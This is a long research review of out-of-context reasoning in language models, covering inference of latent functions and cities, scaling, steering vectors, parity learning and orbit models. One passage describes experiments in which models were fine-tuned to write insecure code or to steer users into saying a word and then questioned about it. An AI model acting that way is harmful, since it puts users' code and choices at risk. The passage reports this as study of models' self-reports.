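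The cause of GPT-4's lead is also unclear. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of either model or the details of its fine-tuning service, so the same settings may have trained the two models differently. *Connecting the Dots* chose those settings in trials on GPT-3.5 alone, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. It also used three versions of GPT-3.5 across the four tasks, but only one of GPT-4. GPT-4's averages are less certain because it had fewer runs, but the main problem is that the two models differ in many ways at once, which more runs wouldn't solve. The paper concludes only that the ability "may improve with scale" and calls for more careful experiments.

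### Two sizes of Llama 3

Treutlein and colleagues compare models within one family only on Parity Learning, where they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 ten times each. Both sizes beat the baseline, but neither was better on every type of question. The small model did better on reflection questions, which ask for a variable's value. The large model did better at putting the value into a string such as "num_0" and at control-flow questions, in which a program prints one of two English words depending on the value.

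The small model may have learned the values better, while the large one was better at using them. But overfitting to 0s and 1s could produce the same pattern, because a bare digit is a valid answer to reflection questions but not to string or control-flow questions. If the small model had overfitted more to digits, it would lose points on those two kinds of question even if it had learned the values at least as well as the large one.

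These results also can't be compared with those of the GPT models, because Llama 3 trained on 384,000 examples and the GPT models on 32,000. Both sizes of Llama used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other. So this is only weak evidence against the idea that a model with nine times as many parameters will be better at stating what it has inferred.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini

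*Out-of-Context Abduction* compared two newer OpenAI models on a related ability. The authors fine-tuned them on 300 questions and answers about the behaviour of each of three invented chatbots, but included no examples of that behaviour. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross replies only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The authors then put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples, and at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. It failed on the other two chatbots. It was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies made up mostly of words beginning with vowels than after seeing none. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

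One possible reason for the failures is that the names Axolotl and Albatross take more tokens to write than Pangolin does. According to the paper, this can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour better than that of the other two.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the models in seven rounds, using answers with more words beginning with vowels each time. GPT-4o first trained on the descriptions began 50% of its words with vowels after four rounds, while GPT-4o without the descriptions needed all seven to reach that level. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate fell after the second round and ended below its starting level, even as the model's behaviour became more like Axolotl's. The authors suggest the model may have been forgetting the earlier training.

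They conjecture that GPT-4o did better because it has more parameters. This is plausible, but there were only two models and one clear success. The task is also easier in one way than inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the training documents state every candidate answer and the model only has to recognise which description fits. In the Functions task, no document mentions the rule "divide by 4 and round down".

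The same two models performed almost equally on a task that does require induction, the experiment with 100 invented agents. GPT-4o reported its learned preferences slightly more accurately than GPT-4o mini did, but GPT-4o mini's choices were slightly closer to the true preferences.

### When larger models generalise less

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) used two such families with public weights, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion and 7 billion). They continued pretraining from intermediate checkpoints, mixing in a small amount of invented text, rather than fine-tuning finished models.

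The text described eight entities with nonsense names. They formed a family tree of categories, which the text never mentioned. The only sign of the tree was that entities in the same category shared properties, much as robins and sparrows share more with each other than with whales. The text gave one extra property, "chubbles bragely", only to the "bisder". The test was whether the model would extend that property to the "ruper", the bisder's closest relative.

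Sobotka and colleagues measured this with what they call the induction advantage. Let E be the relative (the ruper), P the extra property, and C₁, C₂, … similar one-off properties that belong to entities in other categories. For one wording of the sentence, the advantage is

log p(P | E) − average of log p(Cᵢ | E)

and the final score is the average over several wordings. It is zero if the model treats all the properties alike. If the model gives "chubbles bragely" a probability of 2% for the ruper and gives each of the others 1%, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69.

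The models extended the property mostly within its category. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, leaving nothing to indicate the categories. But with the same amount of data, the effect shrank as the models got larger. In the Pythia family it was strongest at 70 million parameters, and in OLMo 2 it was stronger in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

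The authors suspect that large models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the entities. They show that the larger Pythia models did memorise faster, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since larger models could memorise faster and generalise less for separate reasons. By a rough count, the text had only about 55 distinct facts, and the models saw them in each of 5,000 training steps. A stronger test would add so many entities that even the largest model couldn't memorise them quickly, and then check whether it regained its advantage.

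Whether the larger models failed at all is also debatable. Nothing in the text implies that the ruper chubbles bragely. The text gives that property to the bisder thousands of times and never to the ruper, so a careful reader might well conclude that only the bisder has it. In Functions or Locations, the data support a right answer, and a model that doesn't give it is wrong. Here the larger models may just have been more cautious. The experiment measured probabilities and didn't ask any model to describe the categories.

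More pretraining had the opposite effect to more parameters. When the researchers introduced the invented text at later checkpoints of the same model, the advantage was mostly larger. So a stronger base model can generalise more if it was pretrained for longer, but less if it has more parameters. Newer commercial models have usually changed in both respects, and these results don't show which effect would be larger, especially since the largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters.

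Shenoy and colleagues found a third pattern in their adapter experiments. Without an adapter, all three sizes of Qwen3 did badly at describing their trained behaviours, but with one, the largest described about twice as many as the smallest. A larger model may therefore contain more information about its trained behaviours, even if it is hardly better at describing them when asked directly.

### Chaining facts without written reasoning

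There is more evidence on a related ability called two-hop reasoning, where a model combines two facts in a single pass through the network. For example, to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, the model has to recall 1989 and then use it to recall Camilo José Cela, without writing down the year.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested models on invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the answers in pretraining. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question would then be where Russ's spouse was born. They made 693 such pairs of facts, trained the models to answer the combined question for 450 of them, and tested the models on the combined question for the other 243.

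Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all did well on the test when they could reason in writing. When they couldn't, all four scored no better than chance, so the more capable GPT-4o had no advantage over the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 3. A network works through its layers in order, so it can't use the second fact if it is stored in an earlier layer than the first. So they trained the first kind of fact into the early layers and the second kind into later ones, but the score stayed close to chance. They suspect the model learns "Hay" as an answer in one document and as a subject in another, and that the two internal forms don't match.

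The result changed when only one of the two facts was invented. After fine-tuning on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect chaining would give roughly 64%, and the model reached a little under a third of that.

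The same contrast appears in the older tasks. GPT-3.5 did fairly well at naming a typical dish of City 50337, a task that combines fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge, but barely beat the baseline at composing two functions it had learned in fine-tuning.

Newer models seem to be better at chaining facts from pretraining. Ryan Greenblatt reported in a 2025 blog post, *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, that models of the time could combine two and even three facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues had also found signs that the gap between answers with and without written reasoning was smaller in larger models. But they considered the effect of model size unclear, because pretraining text can contain the combined fact, so some of the answers given without written reasoning might come from memory.

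Even a large improvement in chaining wouldn't show that models have become better at inferring latents. In a two-hop question, training documents state both facts, and the model combines them when it answers. In Locations, no document states that City 50337 is Paris. The model has to infer that fact from thousands of distances during training before it can combine it with anything else. A model that chains perfectly could still infer the wrong city and therefore recommend the wrong food.

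A better ability to chain facts could still indirectly make some latents easier to learn. Suppose the model has to predict the distance from City 50337 to Sydney. It can memorise the number, or it can link City 50337 to Paris and use what it already knows about the distance from Paris to Sydney. The second method takes two steps in a single pass. If the model can't chain those steps, linking City 50337 to Paris does little to improve its predictions, so training is less likely to create the link. This is speculation, and no experiment described here tests it.

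### What about current models?

There seem to be no published results for the frontier models of 2026 on Functions, Locations, Coins or any similar inductive test, though a longer search might find some. The newest model known to have been tested on Functions and Locations is Gemma 3 12B.

One likely reason is that an inductive test requires access to fine-tune the model, whereas anyone with an account can put documents in a commercial model's prompt. Treutlein and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4 because OpenAI gave them access and computing credits through a programme for researchers, but they still couldn't afford to run Functions on it. Models with public weights avoid the access problem, but they aren't always as capable as the best commercial ones.

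GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 isn't enough to predict how today's models would perform. It is a single comparison between two models whose differences are mostly unpublished, and the later experiments don't show a steady improvement that one could extrapolate.

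## What does fine-tuning change inside the model, and what would that leave out of reach?

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that, in several tasks, adding a single fixed vector to Gemma 3 12B's internal activations had much the same effect as fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning can alter a very large number of weights. If models usually learn hidden structures this way, some structures should be much harder for them to learn than others.

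### One direction for every token

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector of several thousand numbers, which every layer updates. With LoRA's two small added matrices, A and B, a layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into

Wx + (α/r)BAx

where α is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank. If r is 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so BAx is just b multiplied by the number a·x. An adapter like this can only push the activations along one line, more strongly for some tokens than for others. The researchers used r = 64, which allows 64 independent directions and any mixture of them.

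In practice, the pushes varied far less than that. The researchers trained an adapter on one layer and recorded what it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about naval history. They compared all 780 pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was pushing along a single line in both texts.

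A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations. To test whether the adapter's push on the activations alone caused the generalisation, the team extracted the direction of that push and added it to the original model. On the function 3x + 2, this worked in early layers, though less reliably than the adapter. The team also trained steering vectors from scratch, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For functions and cities, they added the vector only at the code name. These trained vectors did at least as well as the adapters on functions, cities and the choice between risky and safe options.

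This is good evidence that most of the relevant ability comes from pretraining. The steering vector has only a few thousand numbers, and the billions of weights that turn it into correct answers were never trained on the function. The vector probably activates circuits the model already has for multiplying and adding, since it's hard to see how it could serve as a lookup table.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, or to get a user to say a certain word, and then asked the models about this behaviour. A single steering vector again did about as well as a rank-1 adapter for these other kinds of self-report. But the vectors for risky choices and for insecure code were almost perpendicular, and swapping them gave scores of only 10% to 22%. So models don't seem to have one general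 mechanism for describing what they have learned.

### Why did training every layer fail?

On Functions and Locations, only one-layer adapters worked for Gemma. An adapter on every layer could have represented the same solution, because its extra matrices can stay at zero, but training didn't produce it.

The researchers' explanation, overfitting, is plausible, but the number of layers may not fully explain the difference between the adapters. The all-layer adapter also trained three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block, while the one-layer adapter trained only one matrix.

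Training every layer doesn't always prevent this kind of generalisation. It worked for risky choices in the same Gemma experiment, and Bozoukov and colleagues found little difference on two of their tasks and an advantage for all layers on the other two:

| Behaviour to report | Model | Correct self-reports, one layer | Correct self-reports, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% |
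| Writing insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 68% |

The tasks may differ in how much a model gains from memorising. "Always take the risky option" fits every training example, so the model gains little by memorising them individually. A function has a different output for almost every input, and a model with enough adjustable weights can learn these outputs one by one. This is speculation, but a researcher could test it by varying the number of distinct inputs while keeping the number of layers fixed.

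A negative result from one LoRA configuration is weak evidence about what a model can infer. The same is true of negative results from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI fine-tunes with an undisclosed procedure.

### Does training only point to an existing concept?

To explain their results, the researchers offer a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the base model already represents the latent and has circuits that use this representation for many purposes. Under this hypothesis, fine-tuning finds a vector that moves the activations towards that representation, and the model can then do everything with the code name that it could already do with the concept.

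Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in an online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*. GPT-4 can discuss the function x − 176 when it appears in the prompt, so the model must be able to represent it internally. Before fine-tuning, the name "f" activates this concept only by accident and very faintly. Each training step strengthens the connection slightly because doing so improves the predictions. Byrnes argued that fine-tuning only has to build the connection from the name to the concept, since pretraining has already built the route from the concept to a written definition. The model can represent x − 176 without having seen it before, just as it can write about Gandalf as a Martian pirate without having read about him as one.

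One of the paper's authors agreed that this could explain the results, but noted that the models predicted their training data much more reliably than they stated the latent. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of Byrnes's argument. If a model computes a function by activating the concept, and the concept already leads to a definition, the model should be able to define any function it can compute. But the GPT-3.5 run that computed 1.75x fairly well described it as 3.5x.

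The argument can still hold if training sometimes fits the data another way, such as by memorising, or if a connection can be strong enough for the model to compute a function but not to describe it. Either assumption makes the argument harder to test, because almost any failure would then fit it.

One way to check whether the steering vectors point to concepts is to find the words each vector most directly promotes in the model's output. For the vector that made Gemma cautious, the top results included "lowering", "cautious" and a Chinese word for "reduce". For the Tokyo vector, they included "teger", "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection with the city. That vector may still activate the concept of Tokyo in a later layer, but this method gives no evidence that it does.

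The researchers also checked whether the learned vector matches the obvious candidate, which is the model's average activations for a real concept, such as "London" or "divide_by_four", minus its activations for the code name. Adding this difference to the code name's activations works well in early layers, but the difference had very low cosine similarity with the learned vector. Learned vectors from different training runs also had low similarity to each other.

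These results don't refute the hypothesis, because two vectors can share the useful part and differ in everything else. Suppose each vector has length 1, the useful part is the same in both and has length 0.2, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, although both vectors activate the same concept equally strongly. Some of the differences may date from before training. Each vector started in a random direction and was trained without weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights the task doesn't need, so irrelevant parts of the starting vector could persist.

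The low similarity means that nobody has identified a single direction in Gemma that stands for "3x + 2". A better test would be to remove the part that two successful vectors share and see whether the model can still define the function.

### Which latents should be hard to learn?

If fine-tuning mostly connects names and prompts to concepts the model already has, the model should have trouble inferring three kinds of hidden structure: new combinations, several rules at once, and concepts the base model lacks.

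**New combinations.** The model should find it fairly easy to learn a combination that it can already build from familiar parts, and the results mostly agree. GPT-3.5 learned x + 883, and one steering vector was enough for Gemma to learn 3x + 2. Combining two latents whose names the model has only just learned should be harder. GPT-3.5's weak scores on composed functions fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that two successive computations are hard to do in a single pass.

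The Gemma experiment suggests how the two explanations might be related. Adapters for 3x + 2 worked only in early and middle layers, presumably because the model needs the later layers to use the concept. By the time the model has computed the first function in a composition, it may already be past the layers that could have computed the second.

In Mixture of Functions, training has no code name to attach a vector to. The prompt format would have to activate both functions instead, and a vector that combines two concepts might not mean "either of these" to the rest of the model. We would therefore expect GPT-3.5 to answer questions about the mixture poorly, and it did, although it beat the baseline.

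But a single vector can produce more complicated behaviour than this reasoning suggests. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* also describes a steering vector that made Gemma take risks only when the prompt contained a certain cue, even though the researchers added the same vector to every prompt. They suspect that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the model attends to the cue when it is present, and this makes it favour risk. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what each token attends to, the cue no longer had this effect. They treat this as preliminary evidence for their explanation.

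Gemma could follow this conditional rule but was poor at reporting it. That makes sense if the rule exists only as a pattern of attention and the model never represents "I take risks when I see the cue" as a concept. In this case the hypothesis offers a reason why the model fails to state a rule, but elsewhere it mainly explains successes.

The most direct evidence about concepts the model lacks comes from Mehri and Schütze's *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026). They took facts that a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with random words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on sentences from an invented novel in which, for example, the emblem of Italy shows a crab. The sentences didn't mention continents. They tested whether the model could give the right animal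 for a place that wasn't in the training data, such as Munich.

Whether the fine-tuned model succeeded on new places depended strongly on how the original model represented the continents. Mehri and Schütze trained a linear classifier to read the continent from the model's activations for a place name. They repeated the experiment with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with the model's success on new subjects. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the amount of training data, the number of possible answers, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and how well the model could recall the original facts.

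So a model needs more than the ability to state a fact. A linear classifier can test whether a direction in the activations separates European places from Asian ones. If one does, fine-tuning can attach "crab" to that direction and get every European place right at once. Otherwise, the model has to learn each place individually, which doesn't help it with Munich. All the models got every training example right in both cases, so training scores can't distinguish the two.

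This task is close to inductive out-of-context reasoning, since no training document states the relabelling rule. But Mehri and Schütze didn't ask the models to describe the rule. They fine-tuned all of each model's weights, which is further evidence that training every layer doesn't by itself cause failure.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for terms from a biomedical ontology. Fine-tuning rarely helped a model with terms outside the training data unless the model already had partial knowledge of them. This is weaker support, because many facts about such terms can't be inferred from other facts, and only prior knowledge could help with those.

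Both studies are correlational, but Yang and Park changed the representation directly in their small models of cities. Supplying each city's true coordinates to the model's layers throughout training raised accuracy on the hard test from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. The improvement therefore came from the correct coordinates and not just from having a consistent marker for each city.

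Yang and Park also pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and later training on the missing relations failed to join them. None of the 25 runs did clearly better than chance on the test. Yang and Park could join the maps by training the model's activations to match those of a model that had a single map. So the network could represent a single map, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce one.

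The hypothesis explains the simplest failures less well. GPT-3.5 certainly had the concept of adding 5 and knew of Ankara. If training only has to strengthen a connection to an existing concept, it is unclear why the model learned x − 1 but not x + 5. Neighbouring concepts, such as "add 2" and "add 5", may have similar representations, so that connecting to the wrong one already gives part of the benefit of connecting to the right one. Nobody has tested this explanation on those failures, and the hypothesis by itself doesn't predict which of two familiar concepts a model will miss.

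### Why the same mechanism can produce false associations

A theory of how fine-tuning spreads new information should also explain why that information sometimes spreads too far. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied this with invented people in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. The training data stated where each person lived but gave the language they spoke for only some of them, and the model had to supply it for the others.

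The simplest case has two people and three training facts. A 1 in this table means that training has established an association:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

Any number in place of the question mark fits the training data. The number the model learns depends on which of the equally well-fitting solutions gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to find.

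Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a one-layer transformer. Transformers normally have separate "value" and "output" matrices and use their product. The factorised version trains the two matrices separately, while the combined version trains their product as a single matrix. Both can represent the same functions if the separate matrices are large enough. In an experiment with 80 people, both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the factorised version gave the right answers for people like Raul.

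The difference comes from two ways of measuring the size of a matrix. Training the combined matrix favours a small Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the table above, this norm is √3 ≈ 1.73 if the missing entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so training favours 0 and the combined version learns nothing about Raul's language.

Training the two matrices separately favours a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. A matrix has few non-zero singular values if its rows are mostly copies or mixtures of one another. With a 0 in the missing place, the singular values are about 1.62 and 0.62, which add up to 2.24. With a 1, Raul's row is identical to Alice's, and the singular values are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The factorised version therefore fills in a 1, predicting that Raul speaks French.

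This calculation does not depend on what the columns mean, so gradient descent favours the simplest completed table even when the two properties are unrelated. If the second column were "codes in Java", the numbers would be the same, and the model would predict that Raul codes in Java because Alice does.

The theory also predicts that a few examples are enough. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right answer for someone like Raul outscores every wrong answer by at least √(m/n) or 1, whichever is smaller, where m is the number of people whose language the training data states and n is the number whose language it leaves out. For the training examples, the margin is at least 1. If the data states the language of one person in five, the guaranteed margin for the rest is √(1/4) = 0.5, so the right answer still scores highest.

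Huang and colleagues then tested five real language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one true association and four invented ones. They ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model assigned to each, counting the top rank as 0, and reported the average rank of the expected answer. For the true association, which paired cities with languages, the average was between 0 and 0.13, so the models were nearly always right. For the invented associations, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55.

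Guessing at random among the five languages would give an average rank of 2. By that standard, the models learned the invented association in 17 of the 20 tests. The worst result was for Qwen 2 7B when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages. Pretraining had probably made the real language more likely, and the few training examples didn't overcome this.

The theory covers a single layer with simplified attention, so it gives a possible explanation for what larger models do, but not a proof. It also concerns deducing implications rather than inferring a latent from many documents, since the training data states outright where Raul lives.

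The guarantee doesn't hold when m is 0, that is, when the data never shows the two properties together. This is the case in the Functions task, where the connection between a code name and a definition has to come from what the model learned in pretraining, and this theory doesn't describe how.

### When models generalise in an unexpected way

In Terry's experiment on sports teams, fine-tuning may have trained a different concept from the one the researcher had in mind. The Southern and coastal models both moved away from the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in similar ways, rather than in opposite political directions. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original model gave 9 with near certainty.

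Besides focusing on sport, both training sets consisted entirely of short, confident opinions, while the original model tends to say that it has no personal opinions. Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions. On the steering-vector account, a vector for "state a preference" would improve predictions on both training sets, and learning the region as well might improve them little further.

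He also suggests that training may have made the models less coherent, and their explanations support this. When asked to justify its answer on abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." If the ratings were partly noise, there may be no political generalisation to explain.

The data may not have separated the two regions cleanly either. Florida and Georgia, for example, are both Southern and coastal, and the paper doesn't say how it treated them. A third model trained on teams from the whole country would be a useful control. If its politics shifted in the same way, the teams' region would not be the cause.

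In a different kind of experiment, a model learned to predict its data almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. The transformer started from random weights and saw only sequences of positions, so it was not a language model. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

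Newton's law of gravitation had generated all of this data, so Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned anything like it. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces for our solar system. A model that already computed forces internally should have needed very little training data, but this model's predictions were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and one depended on a single mass and not on distance.

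The five formulas don't show that the model had five laws of gravity, because a program that searches for formulas will find an odd one in any sufficiently noisy set of predictions. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the formulas.

This result fits the idea that training has trouble reaching a concept the model lacks, since nothing in the pretraining data mentioned force. But the model also had little reason to develop the concept, because a planet's past positions determine its ellipse, and continuing the ellipse gives the next position. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still gave the correct set of legal moves, which was all the original task required.

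*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the failure came largely from how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more closely related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

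They trained new models on continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions, so that the models learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. Two are enough for Newton's method. If r(t) is the current position, Δt is the time between observations and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

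The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. With only two positions, a model can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit.

In the models that saw two positions, a linear readout could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999. In the models that saw 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a linear readout could recover the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The same kind of network had learned something closer to Newton's method when it saw two positions and something closer to Kepler's when it saw 100.

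Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by keeping the sun's mass fixed, so that the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Their readout shows that the model contains information about the force, but not that the model can use it in a new task. The restriction that produced Newton's forces also made the predictions less accurate than those of models given 100 positions. A researcher choosing by prediction error alone would have picked the models given 100 positions, which fit ellipses instead.

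## Are any of these limits fundamental?

The orbit models moved from fitting ellipses to something like Newton's method when researchers changed how many past positions the models received as input. A fundamental limit would remain after a change like that, and also with a stronger model, more documents of the same kind and a different training method.

A model can fail to infer a latent for three reasons, and only the first would stop every possible learner. The documents may not determine the latent. They may determine it, but gradient descent can't find it in a reasonable time. Or gradient descent may be able to find it, but the training used so far doesn't produce a form of it that the model can use.

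The Parity Learning task is the best place to compare these explanations, since anyone can calculate exactly what its documents imply.

### When two answers fit every document

In each Parity Learning run, four of the eight variables are 1 and four are 0. Each document is a short Python program that adds some of the variables and prints 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

Suppose every document added exactly four variables, for example A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 and D = 1. The sum is 2, which is even, so the program prints 0. If we flip all the values, the program still prints 0, because each of the four terms changes by one and the sum therefore changes by an even number. The flipped version of any assignment fits all the documents equally well, so more such documents wouldn't show which one is correct. Knowing that half the variables are 1 wouldn't help either, because that is also true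 of the flipped version.

One document with five terms settles the matter, because flipping five terms always changes the printed digit.

The two assignments are equally simple, so a preference for simple rules can't choose between them, though it could choose between the candidates that the data left open for the function "kwoats". A model trained only on sums of four could do no better than guess, and would get either all eight variables right or all eight wrong. It could still determine whether two variables are equal, one of the test questions in *Connecting the Dots*, because flipping both doesn't change the answer.

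The real documents had four, five or six terms, so they did determine the values. Eight documents are enough if none follows from the others, and each GPT-3.5 run had 32,000.

The task is also easier than it looks because the program that generated the documents could pick the same variable more than once. Two copies of a variable cancel out, so A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of the documents reduced to a single variable this way, which is roughly 240 documents per variable that in effect give its value.

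None of the failures in the earlier sections clearly comes from missing information. The closest case is a hypothetical one, with two unnamed coins and a single flip per document.

### Easy for algebra, hard for averages

Solving for the variables takes only school algebra. If A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is even, then E must be 1. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, subtracts one equation from another in this way until it has isolated every variable. With d variables, it needs on the order of d documents and d³ steps.

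In ordinary training, a neural network predicts each document separately, and the errors, usually averaged over a batch, determine how its weights change. It never subtracts one document from another. Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model to describe learners that rely on averages. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman define it as a model in which the learner can only query how often some property holds among all labelled examples, without seeing any individual example. The answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ.

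In the standard version of the parity problem, a coin flip decides whether each variable is in a document. A guess that is wrong only about E gives the right digit for every document without E and the wrong digit for every document with E, so it is right half the time. Any other wrong guess is also right exactly half the time, no matter how many values it has wrong, so the learner gets no signal that it is getting closer.

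This is the source of the hardness. If N candidates are all uncorrelated in this way, then to do noticeably better than guessing, either the number of queries or 1/τ has to be at least ½N^(1/3). With n variables there are 2ⁿ candidates, which gives:

| Variables | Candidates | Minimum for queries or 1/τ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 million | 51 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 52,000 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 5 billion |

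*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a related result for training on a finite set of examples. If the gradients contain small worst-case errors, no gradient-based method can learn a random large parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables.

The assumption about errors matters, although *Connecting the Dots* doesn't discuss it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from individual examples, can learn parity if the network starts from specially designed weights, but gradient descent with a little added noise can't. Those weights are a mathematical construction. In an experiment, an ordinary network fitted its training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones.

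### Why this can't explain errors with eight variables

GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of about 80% over ten runs, compared with 50% for guessing. Treutlein and colleagues introduce the parity task as a widely studied hard problem, and that difficulty might seem to explain the missing 20 points.

But with eight variables the lower bound is three queries, and a laptop could check all 256 assignments against the data in moments. Kim and Suzuki's theorem describes what happens as the number of variables grows and leaves the constants unspecified, so it implies nothing about any particular small number of variables.

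The documents also gave more help than the theory allows. With only four to six terms per document, a partly right guess does score better than a bad one. A guess that is wrong about w of the eight variables gets a document right if an even number of its terms come from those w. For a document with n terms, the probability of this is

½ × (1 + (1 − w/4)ⁿ)

Averaged over the three lengths, a guess with one wrong value is right 62% of the time, and a guess with two wrong values is right 52% of the time. The mirror image gets every value wrong but is right 67% of the time, because it fails only on sums of five. Accuracy therefore gives the model a signal to follow, but the signal is faint until the model is close to the correct values, and it also peaks at the mirror image.

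Barak and colleagues found that several kinds of ordinary network learned small parities. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with a larger exponent when the parity depended on more bits, so training is manageable for small problems but slow for large ones.

The errors may have occurred simply because the fine-tuning was too short. With 32,000 documents in batches of 64, each GPT-3.5 run made only 500 updates to the weights, and models tend to learn parity in a sudden jump. If six of the ten runs had learned every value and the other four scored at chance, the average would be exactly 80%.

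It would also be 80% if every model were 80% sure of every value. A model that worked out its training answers from those values would then rarely do much better than chance. If its errors were independent, it would get a sum of five different variables right 54% of the time (½ × (1 + 0.6⁵)). A run that predicted such sums well but stated the values correctly only 80% of the time would have a statement failure, like the one with 1.75x. Comparing each run's score for predicting sums with its score for stating values would be an easy way to find out.

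### When the hardness would matter

Parity becomes a serious obstacle with many variables, and more so if some documents are wrong. Gaussian elimination relies on adding documents together, and this also adds up their errors. If each printed digit is wrong with probability η, the sum of s documents gives the right digit with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ

When a quarter of the digits are wrong, combining two documents gives the right answer 62.5% of the time. Combining eight gives it 50.2% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

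Checking every candidate would still work with eight variables but not with several hundred, and nobody knows an efficient method. The algorithm by Blum and colleagues needs a number of steps and examples that grows as 2^(cn/log n), where n is the number of variables and c is a constant. This is only slightly better than trying everything. So a set of documents can fully determine a latent that no known algorithm could extract from it, even one that is free to compare documents.

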